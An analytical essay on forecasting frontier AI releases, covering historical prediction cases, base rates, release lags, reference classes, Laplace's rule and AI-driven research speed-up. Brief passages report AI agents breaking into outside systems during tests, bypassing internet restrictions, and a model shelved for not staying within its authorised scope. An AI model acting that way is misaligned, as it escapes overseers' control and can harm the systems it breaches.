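Rutherford was right about the processes he knew, but he mistakenly extended his verdict to processes nobody had discovered. That required knowledge that Popper says people can't have. Popper's argument therefore counts against confidently saying that an invention will never come as much as against confidently describing it in advance. If a forecaster can't see how the next jump in AI would happen, that is very weak evidence about whether it will happen.

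Szilard's patents show that foresight can be gradual. In 1933 he knew the mechanism but not which material would work. H. G. Wells knew even less in 1914, when his novel *The World Set Free* described atomic bombs and dated the release of atomic energy to 1933. Wells knew that radioactive atoms contain a great deal of energy and could imagine uses for it, but he didn't know how to release it. The date was luck, and people remember the novel because it came close. But his prediction of what atomic energy could be used for was a sensible inference from the physics of the time, and Szilard had read the book the year before his idea.

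The case also shows that a forecast can affect what it predicts. Rutherford's dismissal prompted the idea that refuted it. McDonough finds a similar effect in Marx, whose account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists a chance to correct them. The British Admiralty also kept the main patent secret from 1936 until after the war, so a member of the public who called the chain reaction unknown in 1937 would have been wrong.

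### Clarke's satellites

Arthur C. Clarke, later a famous science fiction writer, came much closer to a full description. In the October 1945 issue of the magazine *Wireless World*, he proposed using satellites to relay radio and television signals around the world. The proposal rests on a formula that astronomers had known for centuries. A satellite in a circular orbit of radius r goes round the Earth in a time T, where

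r = (GMT² / 4π²)^(1/3)

Here G is the constant of gravitation and M is the mass of the Earth. If T is one rotation of the Earth, r is about 42,000 km, measured from the Earth's centre. A satellite orbiting above the equator at that distance from the centre stays over the same spot, so an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently. Clarke calculated that three equally spaced satellites could cover nearly the whole planet.

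In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke correctly described in Wireless World how three satellites in 24-hour orbits could relay radio signals around the world. In a letter to the magazine earlier that year, he had placed the idea perhaps half a century ahead, but NASA launched the first satellite into a 24-hour orbit 18 years later, in 1963. He also expected the satellites to be crewed space stations supplied by rocket. The transistor, which Bell Labs researchers demonstrated in 1947, helped engineers build small electronics that could run for years without repairs.

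MacIntyre's argument survives Clarke's 1945 article only if the invention is the concept of the satellite, which Clarke invented rather than predicted. If the invention is the working satellite, which engineers made nearly two decades later, then Clarke predicted most of it. AI forecasters mostly need this second meaning, because a record release is a working product that customers can use, and the idea behind it may have been in print for years.

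### Why a rate can be predictable when the content isn't

Suppose laboratories are working on 200 projects, each with an independent 0.3% chance of producing a record release in the coming month. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^200 = 45%

A forecaster who had to name the project that will succeed would be wrong 99.7% of the time, even after picking one of the best candidates. The same forecaster could give a 45% chance that some project will succeed and be well calibrated. The numbers are invented to match the estimate for December, but the difference between asking which project will succeed and asking whether any will doesn't depend on them.

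The forecaster doesn't need a list of the projects either. If the number of projects and their average chance of success stay about the same, the rate of past successes shows roughly how often to expect new ones. This holds as new projects replace those that succeed or fail, even if the ideas behind next year's records are entirely different from this year's.

This works less well when the projects share a cause of success or failure. If all 200 needed the same scarce chips, a shortage would delay them together, and the number of successes would vary more from month to month. It also fails if promising projects run out. A steady rate is evidence that neither problem has arisen so far.

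Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made a forecast of this kind in 1965. The number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about every year, and he predicted that it would rise from around 60 to 65,000 by 1975. Over those ten years, engineers had to solve many manufacturing problems, most of which he hadn't named. The most complex chips of 1975 came close to his figure, but by then he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years.

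### Multiple discovery

If many people work on the same problems, several should sometimes find the same answer. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately, and the telephone. They argued that inventions come when the necessary knowledge is in place and enough capable people are looking, so a particular inventor is rarely essential.

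In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had examined, each made independently by more than one scientist. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton suggested that many discoveries with a single discoverer would have had more if other scientists hadn't stopped when they heard the news. As evidence he pointed to scientists who abandoned work because someone else had published first, and to others who hurried because they feared someone would.

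Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies creativity, offered a different explanation in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979). He reasoned that if discoveries became inevitable at a certain point, large numbers of people should often make the same one at about the same time. He collected 579 multiple discoveries and found that the number of discoverers per discovery followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 0.8, as expected if many people each have a small, independent chance of success.

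The table below compares his counts with that Poisson distribution. The last column shows a geometric distribution, in which n + 1 discoverers are a fixed fraction (here 22%) as likely as n.

| Independent discoverers | Simonton's count | Poisson, mean 0.8 | Geometric, ratio 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 435 | 449 |
| 3 | 104 | 116 | 101 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The Poisson distribution fits fairly well, but the geometric one fits better. The main objection to Simonton's finding is that the data can't distinguish the Poisson distribution from other curves that fall steeply. Its shape is most distinctive for discoveries with zero or one discoverer. Historians can count discoveries that two or more people made, but they can't count those that nobody made, and they have no complete list of those that only one person made.

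The estimated share of possible discoveries that nobody made in a given period depends heavily on the choice of curve. It is 45% under the Poisson model and 78% under the geometric model. Merton's list fits the Poisson distribution less well, since 11 of its cases have six or more discoverers and the best-fitting Poisson curve predicts about two.

Critics also doubt whether the lists contain true duplicates. Two people may have invented "the steamboat" with different engines and hulls, and a historian who uses one name for both counts them as a multiple. Broader labels produce more multiples. A complete description, which Popper and MacIntyre say nobody can give in advance, would often show that the inventions were different.

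Simonton's Poisson distribution describes the number of discoverers per discovery, whereas the one behind the monthly estimates describes the number of records per month. Even if his result were secure, it wouldn't show that AI records arrive at a constant rate. The study of multiples does support the idea that when one person invents something, others are often close to inventing it too. The timing of an advance then depends less on one person's inspiration, which helps explain why the rate of advances can stay steady.

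### How a hundred named forecasts fared

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time.

The successes include home computers that communicate with the outside world and pocket telephones. The failures include artificial moons to light large areas at night and human hibernation lasting months or years. Nearly every entry says what an invention would do but not how it would work, so the list is a fair test of whether inventions can be predicted from a partial description. Such predictions are clearly possible, but Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. If "very likely" means an 80% chance, about 80 of the hundred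 should have come true.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. He attributed the difference to steady trends in capability and cost, which were already visible in 1967. Someone who knew that computers were getting cheaper every year could work out that homes would eventually have them, but there was no similar trend from which to predict hibernation.

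Knowing the rate therefore helps to predict some of what will be invented. It helps most with uses that become practical when a known quantity passes a known level, and least with inventions that need a discovery of an unknown kind.

Albright's score measures how many entries on the list came true, but not how many of the century's important inventions the list left out. A forecaster can avoid false predictions by making only safe ones. Counting the omissions would require a separate list of important inventions, compiled with hindsight.

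### What people knew about reasoning models before o1

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, much of the idea behind them was already public.

In January 2022 *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues at Google) showed that large models solve more problems if the prompt includes examples of written-out reasoning. Two months later *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues) described a way to train on such reasoning. The model writes out its steps for problems with known answers, the researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. In May 2023 *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI) used a second model to grade each step of a solution.

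Researchers had also studied the benefit of letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., August 2024) reported that on some problems this extra computing let a small model beat one 14 times larger.

Rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning had also reached the press. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery, and that some staff saw promise in a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI reasoning project, code-named Strawberry, with similarities to STaR. By then, a careful reader could have predicted that OpenAI would release a model that reasons at length.

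The release date was harder to predict. Someone who read the first report in November 2023 and then expected a release each month would have been wrong every time until September 2024. The July report was a better guide, since the release followed two months later.

Outsiders didn't know the method or how well it would work. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition for strong American school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It also showed that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more time to think. But OpenAI didn't publish the details of the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

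Many outsiders guessed that o1 graded individual steps or searched through a tree of possible solutions, because published research pointed that way. DeepSeek later found a simpler method, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which rewarded a model for correct final answers and for using the right format. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried step-by-step grading and tree search, but reported that neither worked well for it. A forecaster relying on papers from early 2024 could have correctly predicted what the models would do but still been wrong about how to build them.

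Other companies followed quickly:

| Model | Company | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 Nov 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 Nov 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 Dec 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 |

These aren't independent discoveries in Merton's sense, because every company on the list had seen that o1 worked before it released its own model. Knowing that a problem has a solution is a large part of K, even without knowing the solution itself. Still, ten weeks is a short time to build such a model from nothing. In February 2024, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, as part of its work on mathematics, so it had some of the parts before OpenAI's launch. It might have reached the same result without o1, though nobody can say how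 much later.

The o1 case supports Popper's premise that new knowledge changes the course of events, since the frontier rose more than twice as fast after o1 as it had with earlier models. His premise that nobody can predict new knowledge holds here only if it means that nobody can describe an invention completely in advance. No outsider is known to have had o1's full method before its release, but its function, rough approach and a code name had already been published.

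Without any of this information, a forecaster at the end of August 2024 could have counted five record releases in the 18 months since GPT-4, which gives a 24% chance of another in September. A new record that month, which o1-mini set, was therefore not very surprising, but the forecaster could not have told from the count that the trend was about to change.

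## The gap between building a capability and releasing it

Reuters first wrote about OpenAI's reasoning project ten months before o1-mini took the record. The table of records dates the advance to 12 September 2024 because it lists each model by the day customers could first use it. A base rate calculated from those dates measures how often companies release better models, which depends on both how fast they build them and how long they wait before releasing them.

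### Five dates for one model

A model can have five different dates:

- End of training: the developer has a version that it could release.
- First internal use: the developer's own staff start working with it.
- First outside test: another organisation examines it.
- Restricted release: selected customers get access.
- General release: anyone can buy access.

Companies can skip a stage or combine several. Claude Fable 5.2 had its general release on the same day as the restricted release of its twin, Mythos 5.2. The public still didn't get everything the model can do, because Fable 5.2 routes some cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as Zvi notes.

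The end of training is the hardest date to pin down, because developers keep adjusting a model until they release it. Some abilities can weaken during these adjustments. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and according to Zvi, that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

Outside tests usually become public some time after they happen. METR tested o1-preview and GPT-4 before their release, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the o1-preview assessment under the model's release date, 12 September 2024, and the GPT-4 assessment under a date three days after release.

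A company may also have good reasons to wait between restricted and general release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for a system that can find security flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit, so releasing the system to both at once favors the attacker. Giving defenders access first offsets this advantage but delays the company's sales. In the paper's simulations, some period of early access for defenders was the company's best policy across the range of assumptions tested. The capability estimates came from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the ideal length of the period is much less certain than the reason for having one.

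### Four timelines

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). Bill Gates has written that he watched it answer 59 of 60 biology questions correctly that September. Microsoft put it into a preview of its Bing search engine in February 2023 without naming the model, and OpenAI opened it to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March. General release therefore came between six and a half and seven and a half months after training ended.

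Anthropic never made Claude Mythos Preview generally available. METR tested an early version in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. On 7 April, Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) and announced access for selected partners. By then its staff were using the model "quite broadly", according to a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos system card preview*. Landolt and colleagues report that one partner, Mozilla, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release. The first public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June.

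The earliest public date for GPT-6 Astra's capability is 7 August, when OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest risk level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). The rollout began 27 days later, on 3 September, with a limited set of organisations. Astra was evidently capable enough to cause concern before the warning, so 27 days is a minimum for the time between building that capability and releasing it.

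GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date. OpenAI had planned it for October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI still released cheaper models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its list of releases. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, reaching paying users and developers on the same day (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

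While OpenAI waited, Claude Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks and Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mynavi News' Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

Shelving the model may also have changed the base rate. October 2026 had no record release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out that month and beaten GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 had still passed it in November, there would have been 17 records in 27 months instead of 16. The monthly chance would be 47% instead of 45%, although the laboratories would have built the same models.

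### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public account of models that a company has built but not released. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to test results for unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

On 5 November, METR listed four models that were then unreleased. One dates from 2022. METR calls the others Models 2, 3 and 4, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which Zvi identifies as a variant of Model 3. The release therefore came between 40 and 100 days after Model 3's training ended.

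Model 4 was ahead of everything Anthropic had released by the time of METR's report. It scored 178.6 on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, according to a Chinese news report that takes the figures from METR's appendix (新智元, *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速*, 2026).

Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2 gives a score for that model, which METR's figures don't include, and one for an internal model that Zvi presumes is Model 4. He describes Mythos 5.2 as almost a full doubling better than Mythos 5.1, and a doubling is about five points. That would put Mythos 5.2 at around 177, a point or two behind Model 4.

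Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 30 points a year. At that pace, Model 4's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 equaled about seven weeks of progress, and its lead over Mythos 5.2 equals about three. So the internal lead shrinks when a company releases a model and widens again while the company builds the next one.

Including unreleased models also changes the estimated trend. Anthropic had estimated from earlier data that its progress since October 2025 was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure is 1.9, which Infobae attributes to including newer models that had not yet come out. METR's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes Anthropic's estimate. The change in the trend's shape matters more than the change in the figure. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the old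 growth rate before and after it, but that the internal scores rule this out. Anthropic now also describes the change as a steeper slope and no longer as a one-time jump.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

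Even published assessments describe the past. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but it became public only 113 days later.

### How far the lags generalise

| Model | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | 195–225 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Outside test, March 2026 | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 7–37 |
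| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | First public model of its class, 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public warning, 7 August 2026 | Start of rollout, 3 September 2026 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | End of training, August–September 2026 | General release, 9 November 2026 | 40–100 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | News of shelving, 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 50 |

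Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they measure different intervals. Only GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 have a known lag from the end of training to general release. Fable 5.2's lag is much shorter, but two models from two companies are too few to show that lags have fallen.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, there is only an upper limit on the lag between the end of training and release. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026. The cutoff is the date of the latest information in the training data, so training can't have ended earlier, and the lag was at most 183 days. It could be far shorter, because training may have continued for months after the cutoff.

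The sample is also biased towards short lags. A lag can be measured only after a model is released, so Model 4 doesn't have one yet and the unreleased model from 2022 may never have one. On the other hand, several of these models are known in such detail because their makers thought them dangerous, which tends to delay release. As a rough guide, recent flagship models have reached customers weeks or months after they were built, so a forecast for the next month is mostly about models that already exist in some form.

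### How the pauses of 2026 moved dates

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. The effect on release dates depends on which stage of the work stopped.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Such a pause can delay a release that is almost ready. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. That delays a later model, and may not affect release dates until months afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks. This postpones a release only if Anthropic won't launch without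 those tests.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering the training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol came out four days later.

If a release is equally likely to fall on any day of a 30-day month, a two-week delay has a 14/30 (47%) chance of pushing it into the next month. The delay lowers the chance of a release in the first month and raises it in the next, but barely changes the total for the year. Shelving a model removes a release altogether, unless a successor takes its place.

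### Steady inventions, uneven releases

Steady progress can look irregular when the lag between building a capability and releasing it varies. In an invented example, laboratories finish an advance every 30 days, and each scores 1.2 points higher than the last. They release each one 40 to 100 days after finishing it.

| Advance | Finished on day | Lag in days | Released on day | Sets a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
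| 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 | No, advance 2 is already out |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | Yes |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 160 | No, advance 4 is already out |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 150 | Yes |
| 5 | 120 | 45 | 165 | Yes |
| 6 | 150 | 95 | 245 | Yes |

Six evenly spaced advances produce four records, on days 70, 150, 165 and 245. Three models come out within 15 days, and then none come out for 80 days. Two of the four records gain 2.4 points because a weaker model built earlier had not yet been released. A forecaster who saw only the releases might describe a burst, a slump and two large jumps.

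For any two models, the gap between their releases is

release gap = gap between finishing dates + (later model's lag − earlier model's lag)

If the lag between finishing a capability and releasing it were always the same, the release dates would be the finishing dates shifted later by that lag. Only variation in the lag distorts the spacing between releases.

Realistic variation in the lag between finishing a model and releasing it could by itself explain why record-setting releases are unevenly spaced. Suppose laboratories finished a record-setting model exactly every 53 days, and each lag was independent and equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100 days. The standard deviation of the lags would be about 17 days, and that of the difference between two lags about 24. The gaps between releases would then have a coefficient of variation of 24/53, or about 0.46, close to the observed figure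 of about 0.5 for the records up to June 2026. Irregular inventions with constant lags would explain the unevenness equally well.

Varying lags affect the timing of individual releases more than the long-run release rate. As long as the typical lag stays the same and most models come out, companies release about as many models each year as they finish building. If the typical lag grows by 30 days over a year, companies take 395 days to release what they built in 365. The release rate falls by about 8% while the lag is growing, which lowers a 45% monthly chance of a release to 42% even if research hasn't slowed.

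### Quiet months and late jumps

A month without a release can be a month of fast progress. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI already had a better model, so for most of that winter the public judged AI by a system that OpenAI had surpassed. Similarly, nobody set a record between 9 June and 1 September 2026, yet Anthropic finished Model 2 in July and OpenAI had Astra by early August. October had no record either, but Anthropic had finished Model 4 by the end of the month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of public models. These tests can't detect such progress until the models are released.

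The opposite error is to attribute a jump to the month it became visible. Fable 5.2's large gain appeared on 9 November, but Anthropic had finished training Model 3 by the end of September, so the gain is weak evidence of how fast research was going in November.

Lags can also distort estimates of how fast capabilities improved. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates from Anthropic's chart that the model scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. The two models were announced 61 days apart, which implies a gain of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had held Opus 4.6 for 30 days longer than Mythos Preview before release, the models were finished 91 days apart and the rate was 32 points a year. If it had held Mythos Preview for 30 days longer, they were finished 31 days apart and the rate was 94. Anthropic's own estimates ranged from 29 to 67 points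 a year, depending on whether the faster trend started at Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

Knowing that a finished model exists can also change the estimate for the coming month. Suppose Anthropic finished Model 4 on an unknown day in September or October, and that its lag will be between 40 and 100 days, like Model 3's. If the model is still unreleased on 4 December, the chance that it comes out by 3 January is about 70%. But this assumes that Anthropic intends to release it. A forecaster who initially gave that a 50% chance would lower it as weeks passed without a release, and would then put the chance of a release by 3 January at about 26%. The lag range is based on a single model, so neither figure should replace the 45% base rate.

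## What a base rate cannot tell: reference classes, first-time events and changing rates

The 45% base rate comes from comparing December 2026 with all 27 months before it. But November had a record, and only 5 of the 14 earlier months that followed a month with a record had one too. A forecaster who compares December with only those 14 months would get a lower estimate from the same list of releases.

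### One month belongs to many classes

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Simple counts of months with at least one record show how much the choice matters:

| Months compared | Months with a record | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All months since September 2024 | 15 of 27 | 56% |
| Decembers since 2023 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Months right after a month with a record | 5 of 14 | 36% |
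| Decembers right after a November record | 1 of 1 | 100% |

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class. Any event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and each class can have its own frequency. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should move there.

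Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice doesn't settle which class to use for December 2026. The month belongs both to the class of Decembers and to the class of months that follow a record, and neither class contains the other. Only one case falls in both, which is too few for reliable statistics.

*The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Alan Hájek, 2007) argues that this problem is not limited to people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which evidence should shape that belief. Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On his view, there is a chance of a record given that the month is a December, and another given that the month follows a record, but there need not be one true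 unconditional chance.

Records are frequent enough to count. The choice of reference class matters more for a rarer event, such as a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and most current language models use.

| Class | Events counted | Period | Chance in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model advances | 2: the transformer, and training models to reason | January 2017 to November 2026 | 1.7% |
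| Machine-learning advances | 6: the same two, plus deep learning for image recognition, AlphaGo, diffusion image generators and AlphaFold 2 | January 2012 to November 2026 | 3.3% |
| All technologies | 7 that reshaped whole economies | Twentieth century | 0.6% |

The lists for language models and machine learning are judgement calls, and another forecaster could reasonably drop AlphaGo or add GPT-3. The count for all technologies comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. It lists 24 technologies that changed whole economies and dates seven of them, including the computer and the aeroplane, to the twentieth century. Most of these technologies have nothing to do with AI, so the class fits the question loosely.

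A forecaster can still report the range, which is 0.6% to 3.3% a month, or about 7% to 33% a year. That is wide, but it rules out both near certainty within a year and no chance at all. Someone who needs a single number can take a weighted average of the classes. Giving 50% of the weight to language models, 30% to machine learning and 20% to all technologies produces 1.9% a month. Nobody can derive those weights from the data, but any weighted average will fall within the range.

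### Events that have never happened

No record gained 10 points on the ECI in the 24 months from September 2024 to August 2026. That gives a base rate of zero, but two years is too short a period to justify an estimate of zero.

Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this in the eighteenth century. Suppose every month has the same unknown chance p, and that before any data come in, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After n months, s of them with the event, the plausibility of each p is proportional to

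p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

The chance for the next month is the average of p under those weights. The integral of p^a × (1 − p)^b from 0 to 1 is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so the average is

[(s + 1)! (n − s)! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession amounts to adding two imaginary months to the record, one with the event and one without. After 24 months without a 10-point gain, it gives a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of one in the next month.

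The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of an estimate. It asks how large p could be before n empty months became surprising, meaning that they would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 24 months without an event, the upper limit on p is about 12%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). By the same rule, a surgeon who has lost none of the first 24 patients can't rule out a death rate of one in ten.

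Awkwardly, the answer from Laplace's rule depends on the unit of time. If we count the 24 months as 730 days, the chance that the next day passes without an event is 731/732, then 732/733 for the day after, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, most of the terms cancel, so the chance that all of the next 30 days pass without an event is 731/761.

| Record so far | Chance for the next month, counting months | Chance for the next 30 days, counting days |
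|---|---|---|
| One month, no events | 33% | 49% |
| 24 months, no events | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 24 months, 13 events | 54% | 43% |

Calculating by day instead of by month barely changes the estimate for the 10-point gain, because two years of data outweigh the starting assumption. The change is large when there is little data, because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance per month in one calculation and a 50% chance per day in the other. It is also large when events are frequent, because a month counts as at most one success, however many events it contains.

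Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil proposed a repair in *A Time-Invariant Version of Laplace's Rule* (2022). They treat time as continuous instead of cutting it into trials. If an event has not happened during an observed time T, the chance that it happens within a further time t is

t / (T + t)

Only the ratio of t to T matters, so months and days give the same answer. One month after 24 empty ones gives 1/25, or 4%. (For events that have happened before, the chance of no further event is T/(T + t) raised to a power that grows with the number of past events.)

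None of this gives the chance that a transformative system, one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive next month. The time-invariant rule needs a start date. It gives a chance of 0.1% a month counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, 2% from the launch of ChatGPT, and 3.6% from the first reasoning models. No transformative system appeared in any of these periods, so the data give no reason to prefer one start date over another.

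The formulas also use no information about the event except that it hasn't happened. They give a 4% chance to both a 10-point gain and a model that scores 200 on the ECI, although the frontier is at about 174 and the largest gain in the series is 6.64. On the current trend of 14 points a year, a score of 200 is nearly two years away, so its chance is far below 4% next month and should be far above that in the autumn of 2028. Laplace knew about this weakness. After applying his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that anyone who understands astronomy should be much more confident than the rule implies.

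Tom Davidson tried to supply some of the missing information in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). He counted years of AI research from 1956 but rejected Laplace's assumption of a 50% chance in the first year, and set a much lower one by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals. His central estimate was an 8% chance of human-level general AI by 2036, with 1% to 18% as a reasonable range. That is more defensible than 1/26, but it still depends on a choice of reference class, because he had to decide which research goals were comparable.

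### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Even a base rate drawn from many events in a well-chosen reference class becomes inaccurate if the pace of events changes. The main reason to expect a change is that AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In comments that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

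Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implies for research output, which would grow less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. In a simple economic model where coding has a weight of one third, output would double, because the cube root of eight is two. The gain per researcher was above a factor of two in every model Kwa tried. He assumed that each line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

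METR's November assessment of Anthropic looked at the models' scores directly. The estimates below compare the recent pace with the pace before October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from Anthropic's own index | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3–3 |
| METR, with models from other companies included | 1.4 | |
| Anthropic, in the Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 | 1.62–2.28 |

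Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which would be roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up, and until November the company said publicly that it hadn't reached that threshold. In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 described the model as below the threshold and not close to replacing the company's researchers. The August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

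The private version of that report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its review of the risk report, METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

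On 9 November Anthropic wrote in a system card that it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about future models and the company's overall rate of progress. Zvi is less charitable, since the speed-up came out at two or more in 32 of the 100 times that Anthropic refitted its trend. With estimates this close to two, whether the company has crossed the threshold depends partly on how it interprets its own rule. The evidence for a substantial speed-up is much firmer than the evidence for a doubling.

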